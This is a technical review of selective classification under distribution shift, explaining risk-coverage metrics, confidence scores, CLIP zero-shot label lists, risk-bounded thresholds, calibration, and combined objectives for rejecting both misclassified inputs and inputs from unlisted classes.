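# Covariate shift and semantic shift in selective classification, and how the size of the label set changes which one matters

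## Classifiers that can abstain, and two ways their inputs can change

In selective classification, a system labels an input only when some measure of confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains so that a person or another system can deal with the case. An ordinary image classifier labels every picture, however poor the match. Researchers have worked on selective classification since the 1950s, often under the name "reject option". It is most useful where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as in medical diagnosis.

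A classifier and its measure of confidence both come from training on one body of data, and later inputs may differ from that data in two ways. In covariate shift, known things look different, as when a system trained on photographs receives drawings. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes the system has no name for. The question of which shift matters more has reopened with vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text and take their class names from a list the user writes. Heng and Soh (2025) argue in *Know When to Abstain* that when the list is large and adjustable, most shifts in practice are covariate. Other researchers answer that any finite list still leaves classes out.

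### The classifier and the selector

The literature writes a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns to an input x one label from a finite list. The selector g outputs 1 to release that label or 0 to abstain. In most work on neural networks, g compares a confidence score s(x) with a threshold t:

g(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this scheme to deep networks and judged it by two quantities. On a test set of n images they are:

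coverage = (number of images with s(x) ≥ t) / n

selective risk = (number of wrong labels among those images) / (number of those images)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a procedure that uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that keeps the risk below a chosen target with high probability. With a target of 1% error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the classifier answered on 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution, so it no longer applies under either kind of shift.

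Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows one for a network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The network misclassifies about 29% of images when it classifies all of them, and about 6% when it classifies only the half with the highest confidence.

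### One curve, from ten images

Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets three wrong. The table sorts them by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk from accepting that image and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
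| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.71 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.64 | right | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.52 | right | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the last column in one number. Geifman and colleagues compute it as the plain average of the selective risks, here 0.1675. Lower is better, but the AURC depends on both the quality of the ordering and the accuracy of the classifier. Even a perfect ordering, with the three errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10, would give an AURC of 0.0647, because full coverage has to include them.

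Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore proposed a normalised version:

NAURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (R − ideal AURC)

The formula includes R, the error rate at full coverage, because a selector that orders images at random has that error rate on average at every coverage, and so an average AURC of R. An NAURC of 0 means a perfect ordering, and 1 means an ordering no better than chance. For the ten images, the NAURC is (0.1675 − 0.0647) / (0.3 − 0.0647), or about 0.44. Values above 1 are worse than random. For example, if the error at rank 4 changed places with the correct answer at rank 1, the NAURC would be 1.22.

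That jump comes from how AURC weighs errors. An error at rank 1 counts in all ten rows and adds 0.29 to the AURC, while an error at rank 10 adds 0.01. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that with unlimited data the weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs whose confidence is no higher. An error at the median has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this emphasis on high-confidence errors excessive and note that NAURC inherits it. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of the accepted ones, and it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. The right weighting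 depends on the use. Someone who acts only on the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about the errors there. AURC and NAURC remain the usual measures in work on shifts.

Small differences in AURC between papers mean little because papers compute it differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoidal rule between coverage 1/n and 1, which would change the 0.1675 above to 0.1694. Tied scores also add noise. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), one older implementation breaks ties at random, and another lets the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that the scores allow. A language model that has learned in training when to abstain has a single coverage and therefore no curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*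 (2026) compares such models with threshold-based ones by setting the threshold to match that coverage.

### The common confidence scores

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive values that add up to 1 by dividing each exp(z_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. Four of the common scores use only these numbers. The other two use the network's features, its internal numerical description of an image, and need training data.

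| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | the largest softmax value |
| Maximum logit | the largest logit |
| Energy | log of the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes |
| Margin | the largest logit minus the second largest |
| Mahalanobis distance | minus the squared distance from the image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | minus the distance from the image's features to those of the k-th closest training image |

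Energy and the two distances come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the neighbouring field of identifying inputs that come from a distribution other than the training one. In practice, this mostly means identifying inputs from new classes.

The choice of score can matter a great deal even when the labels stay the same. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the NAURC was 0.44 with the maximum softmax probability, 0.77 with the maximum logit and 0.19 with the margin. For VGG16, an older network, the maximum softmax probability did best at 0.18, followed by the margin at 0.21. No score in the table is best for every classifier.

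Only the order of the scores affects the curve, not their values. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that calibration, which adjusts confidence values until they match observed accuracy, does little for selective classification as long as it preserves the ranking. In their experiments, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, improved calibration but not ranking. But temperature scaling can change the ranking, because the softmax value depends on all the logits, so rescaling them may reverse the order of two images. When Cattelan and Silva chose the constant to minimise AURC directly, the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL fell from 0.44 to 0.20. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the margins, since it divides them all by the same constant.

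### A zebra on the list and off it

A classifier trained on photographs might be given a pencil sketch of a zebra. If "zebra" is one of its labels, this is covariate shift, because the sketch looks unlike the training images but has a correct label, which the classifier may still predict. If it isn't, this is semantic shift, because every label the classifier could assign, such as "horse" or "tiger", is wrong.

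| | "Zebra" is on the list | "Zebra" is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | no shift | semantic shift |
| Sketch | covariate shift | semantic shift, with changed appearance as well |

Only the label list differs between the two columns; the drawing and the network are the same. If "zebra" is on the list, abstaining may throw away a correct answer, but if it is missing, abstaining is the only way to avoid an error. The table has two dimensions because the two kinds of change are independent of each other. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes this point by treating semantic and covariate shift as orthogonal axes.

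### Conflicting definitions

In the standard definition of covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label for a given input, p(y given x), stays fixed. In image classification, for example, the mix of pictures changes, but any particular picture keeps its correct label. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses this definition, as do Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *OODBench*, a test collection for vision-language models.

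Heng and Soh write instead that p(y), the frequency of the classes, remains unchanged. Both conditions hold for a set of sketches with the usual number of pictures per class, but only the first holds when someone moves a wildlife camera from a forest to a savannah. The camera then takes more pictures of zebras, which changes p(y), but each picture has the same label it would have had before, so p(y given x) stays constant. Three of Heng and Soh's six altered test sets don't strictly meet their own condition, because they contain only some of the ImageNet classes and so cannot have ImageNet's class frequencies. In all their covariate experiments, however, the true class of every image is still on the classifier's list.

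"Label shift" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In statistics it means that the frequencies p(y) change while p(x given y), the appearance of each class, does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, were thinking of medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. *Online Label Shift* (2023) uses the term in the same way. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) want a classifier to reject whatever it would get wrong. They use "label-shifted" for inputs whose true class is not among the labels. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) had already used the phrase "semantic (label) shift".

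Semantic shift overlaps formally with label shift, because a class that was absent from training and now occurs has gone from zero to positive frequency, which is a change in p(y). *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes semantic shift this way, as a change in p(y), often through new categories. However, the two shifts require different remedies. Lipton and colleagues correct for label shift by estimating the new class frequencies from the classifier's own predictions and adjusting the classifier to match, but no such correction can make it predict a class outside its label set. Papers also define "semantic shift" differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines it through the relationship between input and target, which is closer to what others call concept shift, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats covariate, semantic and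 label shift as separate categories.

From here on, covariate shift means that inputs look different from those in training but still belong to classes on the label list. Semantic shift means that inputs belong to classes that are not on the list. Label shift keeps its statistical meaning of a change in class frequencies, even where a cited work uses the term for unseen classes.

These definitions refer to the list, whereas many papers refer to classes "not seen during training". The two are equivalent for a conventional classifier, because its list is the set of classes in its training data. They differ for a vision-language model, which was very probably trained on images of zebras but still can't label a zebra correctly if the user's list omits the word. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that definitions by category are inadequate for these models, because the categories in web data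 are open-ended and nobody can verify which of them were in a model's training data. This objection is strong against "unseen in training" but much weaker against "not on the list", since anyone can read the list. Names that overlap or differ in breadth ("horse", "animal") still leave room for dispute.

### Classifying with a written list

Most work on this question uses CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the networks on about 400 million images from the web with their captions, so that the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not.

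To classify an image, the user puts each candidate class name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a zebra", and the text network turns each sentence into a vector. The model multiplies the similarity between the image vector and each sentence vector by a constant to get a logit, then predicts the class with the highest logit. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the classes.

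A conventional classifier has a fixed output layer, with one set of weights per class, learned from labelled images. A user can ignore some of its outputs, but adding a class requires examples and further training. CLIP uses sentence vectors in place of those weights, so adding a class requires only one more line of text.

As an invented example, suppose the zebra sketch has logits of 24 for "zebra", 21 for "horse" and 17 for "tiger". The classifier correctly labels it "zebra", with a softmax value of 0.95 and a margin of 3. Deleting "zebra" from the list changes the label to "horse" and raises the softmax value to 0.98 and the margin to 4. Both scores rise even though the label is now wrong, because they compare the remaining names only with one another. The maximum logit falls from 24 to 21. Real images may behave differently, but nothing in the method rules this out, and the softmax has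 no entry for "none of these" unless the user adds one.

The maximum logit has its own weakness in models of this type. According to Lin and colleagues, the score of an ideally trained contrastive model reflects how strongly image and text go together, plus a term that depends on the image alone. Subtracting one logit from another cancels this term, so it does not affect the softmax value or the margin. It remains in the maximum logit and the energy, where it can disturb comparisons between images. When Heng and Soh tested a CLIP model on a mixture of original and digitally corrupted photographs, they measured an NAURC of 1.59 for energy, far worse than random, and 0.23 for the margin. The image-only term may be part of the reason for this difference.

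### ImageNet and its altered versions

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-1K and six related test sets. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training photographs, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. The six other sets contain only ImageNet classes but differ in how the images look or how they were chosen.

| Test set | Content | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
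| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure | all 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white drawings | all 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions such as paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs, picked because a standard network mislabelled them | 200 |
| ImageNet-C | the validation images with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression, at five strengths | all 1,000 |
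| ObjectNet | household objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds | 113 |

The changes differ greatly in severity. Cattelan and Silva report that a ResNet-50, a widely used network, correctly labels 81% of the original test images and 70% of those in ImageNetV2, which differs only in using newly collected photographs. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy is 68% at the mildest corruption level and 27% at the strongest.

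The third column matters for vision-language models. Heng and Soh tested CLIP on all six altered sets, shortening the list to the relevant classes where necessary. They tested EVA, a conventional classifier with a fixed list, only on the sets with all 1,000 classes. The list always includes the true class by design, so these experiments test only covariate shift. Testing semantic shift requires images whose classes are not on the list. Liang and colleagues, for example, use OpenImage-O, a set of 17,256 natural photographs whose classes are not in ImageNet-1K.

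## How each shift lets wrong answers through

The errors of a classifier that never abstains come from three groups of inputs. Familiar inputs belong to listed classes and look like the training data. Changed-looking inputs also belong to listed classes, but covariate shift has altered their appearance. The remaining inputs belong to unlisted classes, whatever they look like. If p is a group's share of all inputs and e is its error rate, then

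total error rate = p(familiar) × e(familiar) + p(changed) × e(changed) + p(unlisted) × 1

The last term contains a 1 because every answer to an input from an unlisted class is wrong. A more accurate classifier can reduce the other two terms but not this one. Some answers to inputs whose appearance has changed are still right, so rejecting that whole group discards them.

### A thousand inputs

In this invented example, a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. It labels 90% of the familiar ones and 70% of the changed-looking ones correctly.

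| Group | Inputs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Changed-looking | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Unlisted classes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 230 |

The next table compares four selectors, each of which does its job perfectly.

| The selector rejects | Answers | Errors | Selective risk | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 0 |
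| unlisted classes | 900 | 130 | 14.4% | 0 |
| everything shifted | 700 | 70 | 10% | 140 |
| every wrong answer | 770 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Rejecting only inputs from unlisted classes loses no right answers, but it leaves 130 in-list errors, more than half of the original total. Rejecting all shifted inputs lowers the selective risk to 10%, but it gives up 140 right answers to avoid another 60 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (140 / 60).

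In this example, changed-looking inputs cause 60 errors and unlisted classes cause 100, so semantic shift matters more. Covariate shift would cause more errors if fewer than 60 inputs belonged to unlisted classes and the changed-looking group stayed the same.

### Bad rankings and outdated thresholds

A real selector has no information about which group an input belongs to. It has only a confidence score and a threshold, and either can fail. In a ranking failure, wrong answers score at least as high as right ones, so no threshold separates them well. In a threshold failure, the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones, but the threshold, chosen on older data, is now in the wrong place.

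Suppose that on a set of new images every right answer scores above 0.8 and every wrong one scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The ranking is perfect, so the NAURC is 0. But if wrong answers scored below 0.6 before the shift and the user set the threshold at 0.6, the selector now accepts every error. AURC and NAURC don't measure this failure because they average over all possible thresholds, so a low NAURC on shifted images means only that a good threshold exists, not that the user has set it.

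Choosing a new threshold can fix a threshold failure but not a ranking failure. Finding that threshold usually takes some labelled examples of the new inputs. To see why it can't fix a ranking failure, suppose that, among the thousand inputs above, the 40 with the highest scores are from unlisted classes and the next 770 are all the ones the classifier gets right. The lowest selective risk at any threshold is then 40 / 810, or 4.9%, so a user who needs 2% can't reach it by abstaining more often.

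Thresholds can also fail by rejecting correct answers. If blur lowers the confidence of answers that are still right, many of them fall below the old threshold. Selective risk then stays low, but coverage falls and the user gets unnecessary referrals.

### A threshold with a guaranteed risk

The threshold procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv makes it easy to see what shift breaks. The user chooses a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, and supplies m labelled images. The procedure then searches for a threshold:

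1. Sort the labelled images by confidence and try the threshold that accepts the more confident half.
2. Count the accepted images, n, and the wrong labels among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, for log₂ m steps (rounded up).

The bound b is the solution of

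Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of steps)

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. Dividing δ by the number of steps accounts for the search trying several thresholds. With 5,000 labelled images, the search takes 13 steps. If δ is 0.001 and the classifier makes no errors on the 1,000 images the selector accepts, b is still 0.94%.

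Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 2%, the selector answered 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which is harder, a ResNet-50 with the same target answered only 26% of the test images. When they counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five best guesses, it answered 59%.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, so without shift, a bad ranking lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the bound. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) shows this loss of coverage with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of bound, a target of 5% and 1,000 labelled images. The selector answered 84.8% of the test images when the score was entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax values spread over the classes. It answered 62.0% when the score was the distance from an image's features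 to the average of its predicted class. With only 250 labelled images, coverage with entropy fell to 70.8%, and no threshold on the distance met the target. These results come from a single training run.

Shift breaks the guarantee because the equation for b uses a count of past errors to bound future ones, which is valid only if the labelled images and the later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, needs a similar assumption. Under shift, the bound still holds for the old population, but the classifier's inputs no longer come from it.

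Suppose a user sets a threshold that gives a selective risk of 2% on familiar inputs, then applies it to the thousand inputs above. The acceptance figures are again invented.

| Group | Accepted | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 560 of 700 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Changed-looking | 120 of 200 | 12 | 10% |
| Unlisted classes | 40 of 100 | 40 | 100% |
| All | 720 of 1,000 | 63 | 8.8% |

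The overall risk is more than four times the target. Without the unlisted classes it would be 3.4%, so a small number of accepted inputs from those classes accounts for most of the wrong answers here. In general, if a fraction u of the accepted inputs belongs to unlisted classes and the risk on the others is r, the overall risk is (1 − u)r + u. When r is small, each percentage point of u adds almost a full percentage point of risk.

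Bounds of this kind are often cautious, so the measured risk can be below the target. In Gogulapati's test with entropy and the 5% target, the selector accepted 8,482 images and got 174 of them wrong, a risk of 2.05%. Accepting 264 more images, all from unlisted classes, would push the risk above 5%. Gogulapati states that the guarantee doesn't extend to shifted data, so it doesn't cover using this margin to absorb errors from shift. Gogulapati also ran no experiments with shifted data.

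Coverage, unlike the new risk, can be measured without labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses coverage as an alarm. It derives a bound on coverage that holds with high probability as long as inputs come from the original distribution, and treats a violation as a sign of shift. In the example above, coverage falls from 80% on familiar inputs to 72% on the whole stream, a drop that such an alarm could detect. The alarm is weakest when the classifier is as confident on shifted inputs as on familiar ones. If the selector also accepted 80% of the changed-looking inputs and 80% of those from unlisted classes, coverage would stay at 80%, while errors from unlisted classes would double to 80.

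### The gap to a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot studied the ranking side of the problem by comparing real selectors with a perfect one. If a classifier has accuracy a when it answers everything, a perfect selector accepts all the right answers before any wrong one. Its accuracy among the accepted inputs at coverage c is therefore

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c otherwise.

The gap at coverage c is this ideal accuracy minus the real selector's accuracy. The area of the gap over all coverages equals the numerator of NAURC, which is the AURC minus the ideal AURC.

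In the example with a thousand inputs, a is 0.77. At 90% coverage the ideal accuracy is 0.77 / 0.9, or 85.6%, and a selector that rejects exactly the inputs from unlisted classes achieves it. At 70% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100%, but a selector that rejects every shifted input reaches only 90%, because it keeps 70 errors on unshifted inputs and rejects 140 correct answers.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap for data without shift and then add terms for practical imperfections:

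gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + (optimisation and shift)

Noise comes from inputs whose correct label is inherently uncertain, such as a picture too blurred for anyone to identify. Even the best score can't flag every error on such inputs, so the perfect selector may be unattainable. Approximation error arises when the classifier is too simple for the task. Sampling error comes from testing on a finite number of images, and optimisation error from imperfect training. The ranking term is the classifier's average probability of a right answer on the inputs where that probability is highest, minus its average on an equal number of inputs that the selector accepts.

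They bound the shift term from above by a measure of distance between the old and new distributions, so a large shift allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. Experiments are needed to show whether the gap grows, and theirs cover only covariate shift. They leave to future work the inputs that a selector should reject as out-of-distribution.

The simplest experiment used two moons, a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, with one class per crescent. Rabanser and Papernot trained a classifier on the original points, then sheared the test points sideways, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them by 1 unit horizontally and −0.5 vertically, keeping their labels. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same experiments, reports a gap area of 0.067 after the rotation and 0.116 after the move.

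The image experiments used CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The network was a ResNet-18 with the maximum softmax probability as its score. Rabanser reports a gap area of 0.004 on clean images, about 0.015 at the mildest strength, 0.046 at an intermediate one and 0.106 at the strongest. The selector also fell further below the ideal under a natural shift in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital.

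Part of this growth reflects lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, because a less accurate classifier makes more errors that can be misranked. The NAURC corrects for this by dividing the gap area by that of a random ordering, which is −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This divisor never exceeds 0.37, so the gap area of 0.106 at the strongest corruption implies an NAURC of at least 0.29 at any accuracy. The NAURC on clean images was probably much lower. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 had an error rate of 7% on CIFAR-10, and at that rate a gap area of 0.004 corresponds to an NAURC of about 0.06. The ranking therefore almost certainly got worse, so a new threshold alone would not have restored the original trade-off between risk and coverage.

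### Why calibration leaves the ranking alone

A natural response to overconfidence is to calibrate the scores. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

Rabanser reports both quantities for three networks on CIFAR-100, without shift. Each cell gives the gap area, then the calibration error.

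| Network | Maximum softmax | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.065 / 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.026 / 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 / 0.066 | 0.032 / 0.050 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but left the gap nearly unchanged. If answers with a score of 0.95 are right 80% of the time and those with 0.90 are right 70% of the time, calibration changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.70. Any method that changes the scores but not their order has the same limit, because at any given coverage the selector accepts the same images and makes the same errors. An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks, which changes the order of the images and some of the predicted labels.

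With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with the logits (−2, −3, −3) for one image and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first image has the higher softmax confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at a temperature of 3 (0.428 against 0.411). They consider such swaps too rare to matter much. That fits their table, but it isn't true in general, because Cattelan and Silva improved AURC by tuning the temperature for it.

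In Gogulapati's results, adding feature distance to a combination of softmax confidence and entropy lowered the calibration error of the predicted error probabilities from 0.026 to 0.019, but the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted test images rose from 8 to 34.

### Calibration under covariate shift

Calibration is more useful against threshold failures. If confidence matches accuracy on the new inputs, a user can estimate the risk at any threshold from the average score of the accepted answers, without labels. But it is hard to keep the scores calibrated when the inputs change. Many methods use importance weighting, which gives each old image a weight equal to its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data, so that old images resembling the new ones count for more. The weights become unstable when the new data contain many images of a kind that was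 very rare in the old data, as when a model trained on photographs is given sketches.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, show that the two distributions don't have to match. They prove that covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged exactly when, for every confidence level s,

average of P(y given x) over old inputs with confidence s = average of P(y given x) over new inputs with confidence s

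Their example has a single number x as input and two classes. The old inputs centre on −0.5 and the new ones on 0.5. The classifier's confidence in class 1 is 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability of that class is 1 − 0.5|x|. Both formulas give the same result for x and −x, and the new distribution is the mirror image of the old one, so the shift changes neither how often each confidence level occurs nor how often class 1 is correct at that level. At a confidence of 0.75, the true probability is 0.5 before and after the shift. The classifier is badly calibrated, but the shift doesn't make it worse at any confidence level.

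This condition became an extra training objective. The network trains on labelled images from the old domains and unlabelled images from the new one. An additional output layer estimates the class probabilities, and the objective penalises differences between the domains' average estimates at the same confidence level.

In one experiment, networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits were tested on photographs of house numbers. The table gives their expected calibration error in per cent, and the last column gives the error after calibration with labels from the new domain.

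| Network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | New objective | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

Temperature scaling barely helped, because it learned its constant from the old domains. The new objective removed roughly half to two-thirds of the error, although for LeNet-5 an earlier method already reached 23.7%. The remaining error is still far too large for a user to set a threshold by reading the scores as probabilities. Calibration with labels from the new domain left an error of about 1% or less, which suggests that labeling some of the new inputs is the more reliable remedy when a user can do it. Dong and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy but not selective risk, so how their method affects abstention is still unknown.

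Their method also assumes that P(y given x) stays the same and that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. Suppose the scores are calibrated for listed classes, so that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If a tenth of the inputs at that confidence now come from unlisted classes, accuracy there falls to 81%. Correcting the scores would require an estimate of that fraction, and the old data contain no examples of unlisted classes to base it on.

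## The view that unseen classes should be rejected and changed appearance tolerated

Much of the research on OOD detection holds that a classifier should abstain under semantic shift, when an input belongs to an unlisted class, and answer under covariate shift, when a listed class merely looks different. A classifier with "zebra" on its list can still correctly label a zebra in fog. If "zebra" is not on the list, any label it gives the animal will be wrong, so abstaining loses no correct answer.

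The two shifts also need different repairs. A user who discovers inputs from a new class can add its name to the list or collect examples of it. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives such data collection as one purpose of detecting new classes. A user with foggy images needs a classifier that copes with fog. If the same alarm goes off in both cases, the user can't tell from it which repair to make. Testing is also easier, because whether a class is on the list doesn't depend on the network. Researchers can label a test set once and use it for every classifier with that list.

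The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* is a standard reference for this view. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) cite it in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* when they define the task as finding inputs that differ in meaning from the known data. Jingkang Yang, the survey's first author, and co-workers coined the term "full-spectrum detection", as Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) note in *ClusterMine*. A full-spectrum test adds altered images of listed classes, such as those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, to the familiar ones and counts flagging the altered images as a mistake. Adaloglou and colleagues hold that an ideal detector is sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift.

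Even a perfect detector of this kind would not remove the errors on inputs whose class is in the label set, and there were 130 of these in the earlier example with a thousand inputs. Some researchers have therefore combined both kinds of error in one objective.

### One objective for two kinds of error

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call the combined task SCOD, short for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The selector should accept right answers and reject everything else, whether the error comes from a confusing image or an unlisted class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, write the goal as follows:

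minimise (1 − c) × P_in(wrong and accepted) + c × P_out(accepted)

while rejecting at most a fixed fraction of all inputs

P_in is a probability among inputs from listed classes, and P_out is a probability among inputs from unlisted classes. The user picks c, between 0 and 1, to set how much worse it is to accept an input from an unlisted class than to make an error on one from a listed class.

A limit on rejections works like a price on each of them. Narasimhan and colleagues use this to turn the problem into a single total cost:

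(1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(wrong and accepted) + c_in × P_in(rejected) + c_out × P_out(accepted)

The optimal rule compares two losses at each input x. Let e(x) be the chance that the best available label is wrong if x belongs to a listed class. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities at x of inputs from listed and unlisted classes, respectively.

cost of accepting x = (1 − c_in − c_out) × p_in(x) × e(x) + c_out × p_out(x)

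cost of rejecting x = c_in × p_in(x)

The total cost adds up these contributions over all inputs, so the best selector takes the cheaper option each time. Dividing both lines by p_in(x) gives the rule to reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × e(x) + c_out × g(x) > c_in, where g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x).

The density ratio g(x) is 2 if such an input is twice as common among unlisted classes as among listed ones. With c_in and c_out both at 0.2, the rule becomes 3e(x) + g(x) > 1. Here it is applied to four invented images:

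| Image | e(x) | g(x) | 3e(x) + g(x) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear and typical | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | accept |
| typical, but fits two listed classes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.30 | reject |
| one label fits well, but the image is unusual | 0.02 | 2.0 | 2.06 | reject |
| somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unusual | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.10 | reject |

The last image shows why the rule needs a sum, since an e(x) of 0.20 and a g(x) of 0.5 would each be acceptable alone. Two older rules are special cases. If c_out is 0, only e(x) matters, and the result is the classical rule for abstaining on doubtful inputs. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, only g(x) matters, and the selector is a pure OOD detector.

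Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a rule of the same form from a different constraint. Their selector must accept at least a fraction t of the inputs from listed classes. Subject to that, it minimises (1 − α) times the error rate among the accepted ones plus α times the fraction of unlisted-class inputs it accepts. The optimal selector accepts x when

e(x) + [α × t / (1 − α)] × g(x)

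is below a threshold. With α at 0.5 and t at 0.9, the density ratio gets a weight of 0.9. This version has a practical advantage, because its weights don't depend on how many inputs come from unlisted classes. That share is usually unknown and can change from day to day. A limit on all rejections, as in the first version, makes the costs depend on it.

The maximum softmax probability can stand in for e(x) but not for g(x). Suppose an image is a zebra with probability 0.90, a horse with 0.09 and a tiger with 0.01. A classifier trained only on horses and tigers rescales the last two probabilities to sum to 1, so it gives "horse" a probability of 0.9. It gives the same 0.9 to an image that is a horse with probability 0.9, a tiger with 0.1 and a zebra with 0. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, no threshold on the maximum softmax probability reproduces the optimal decisions.

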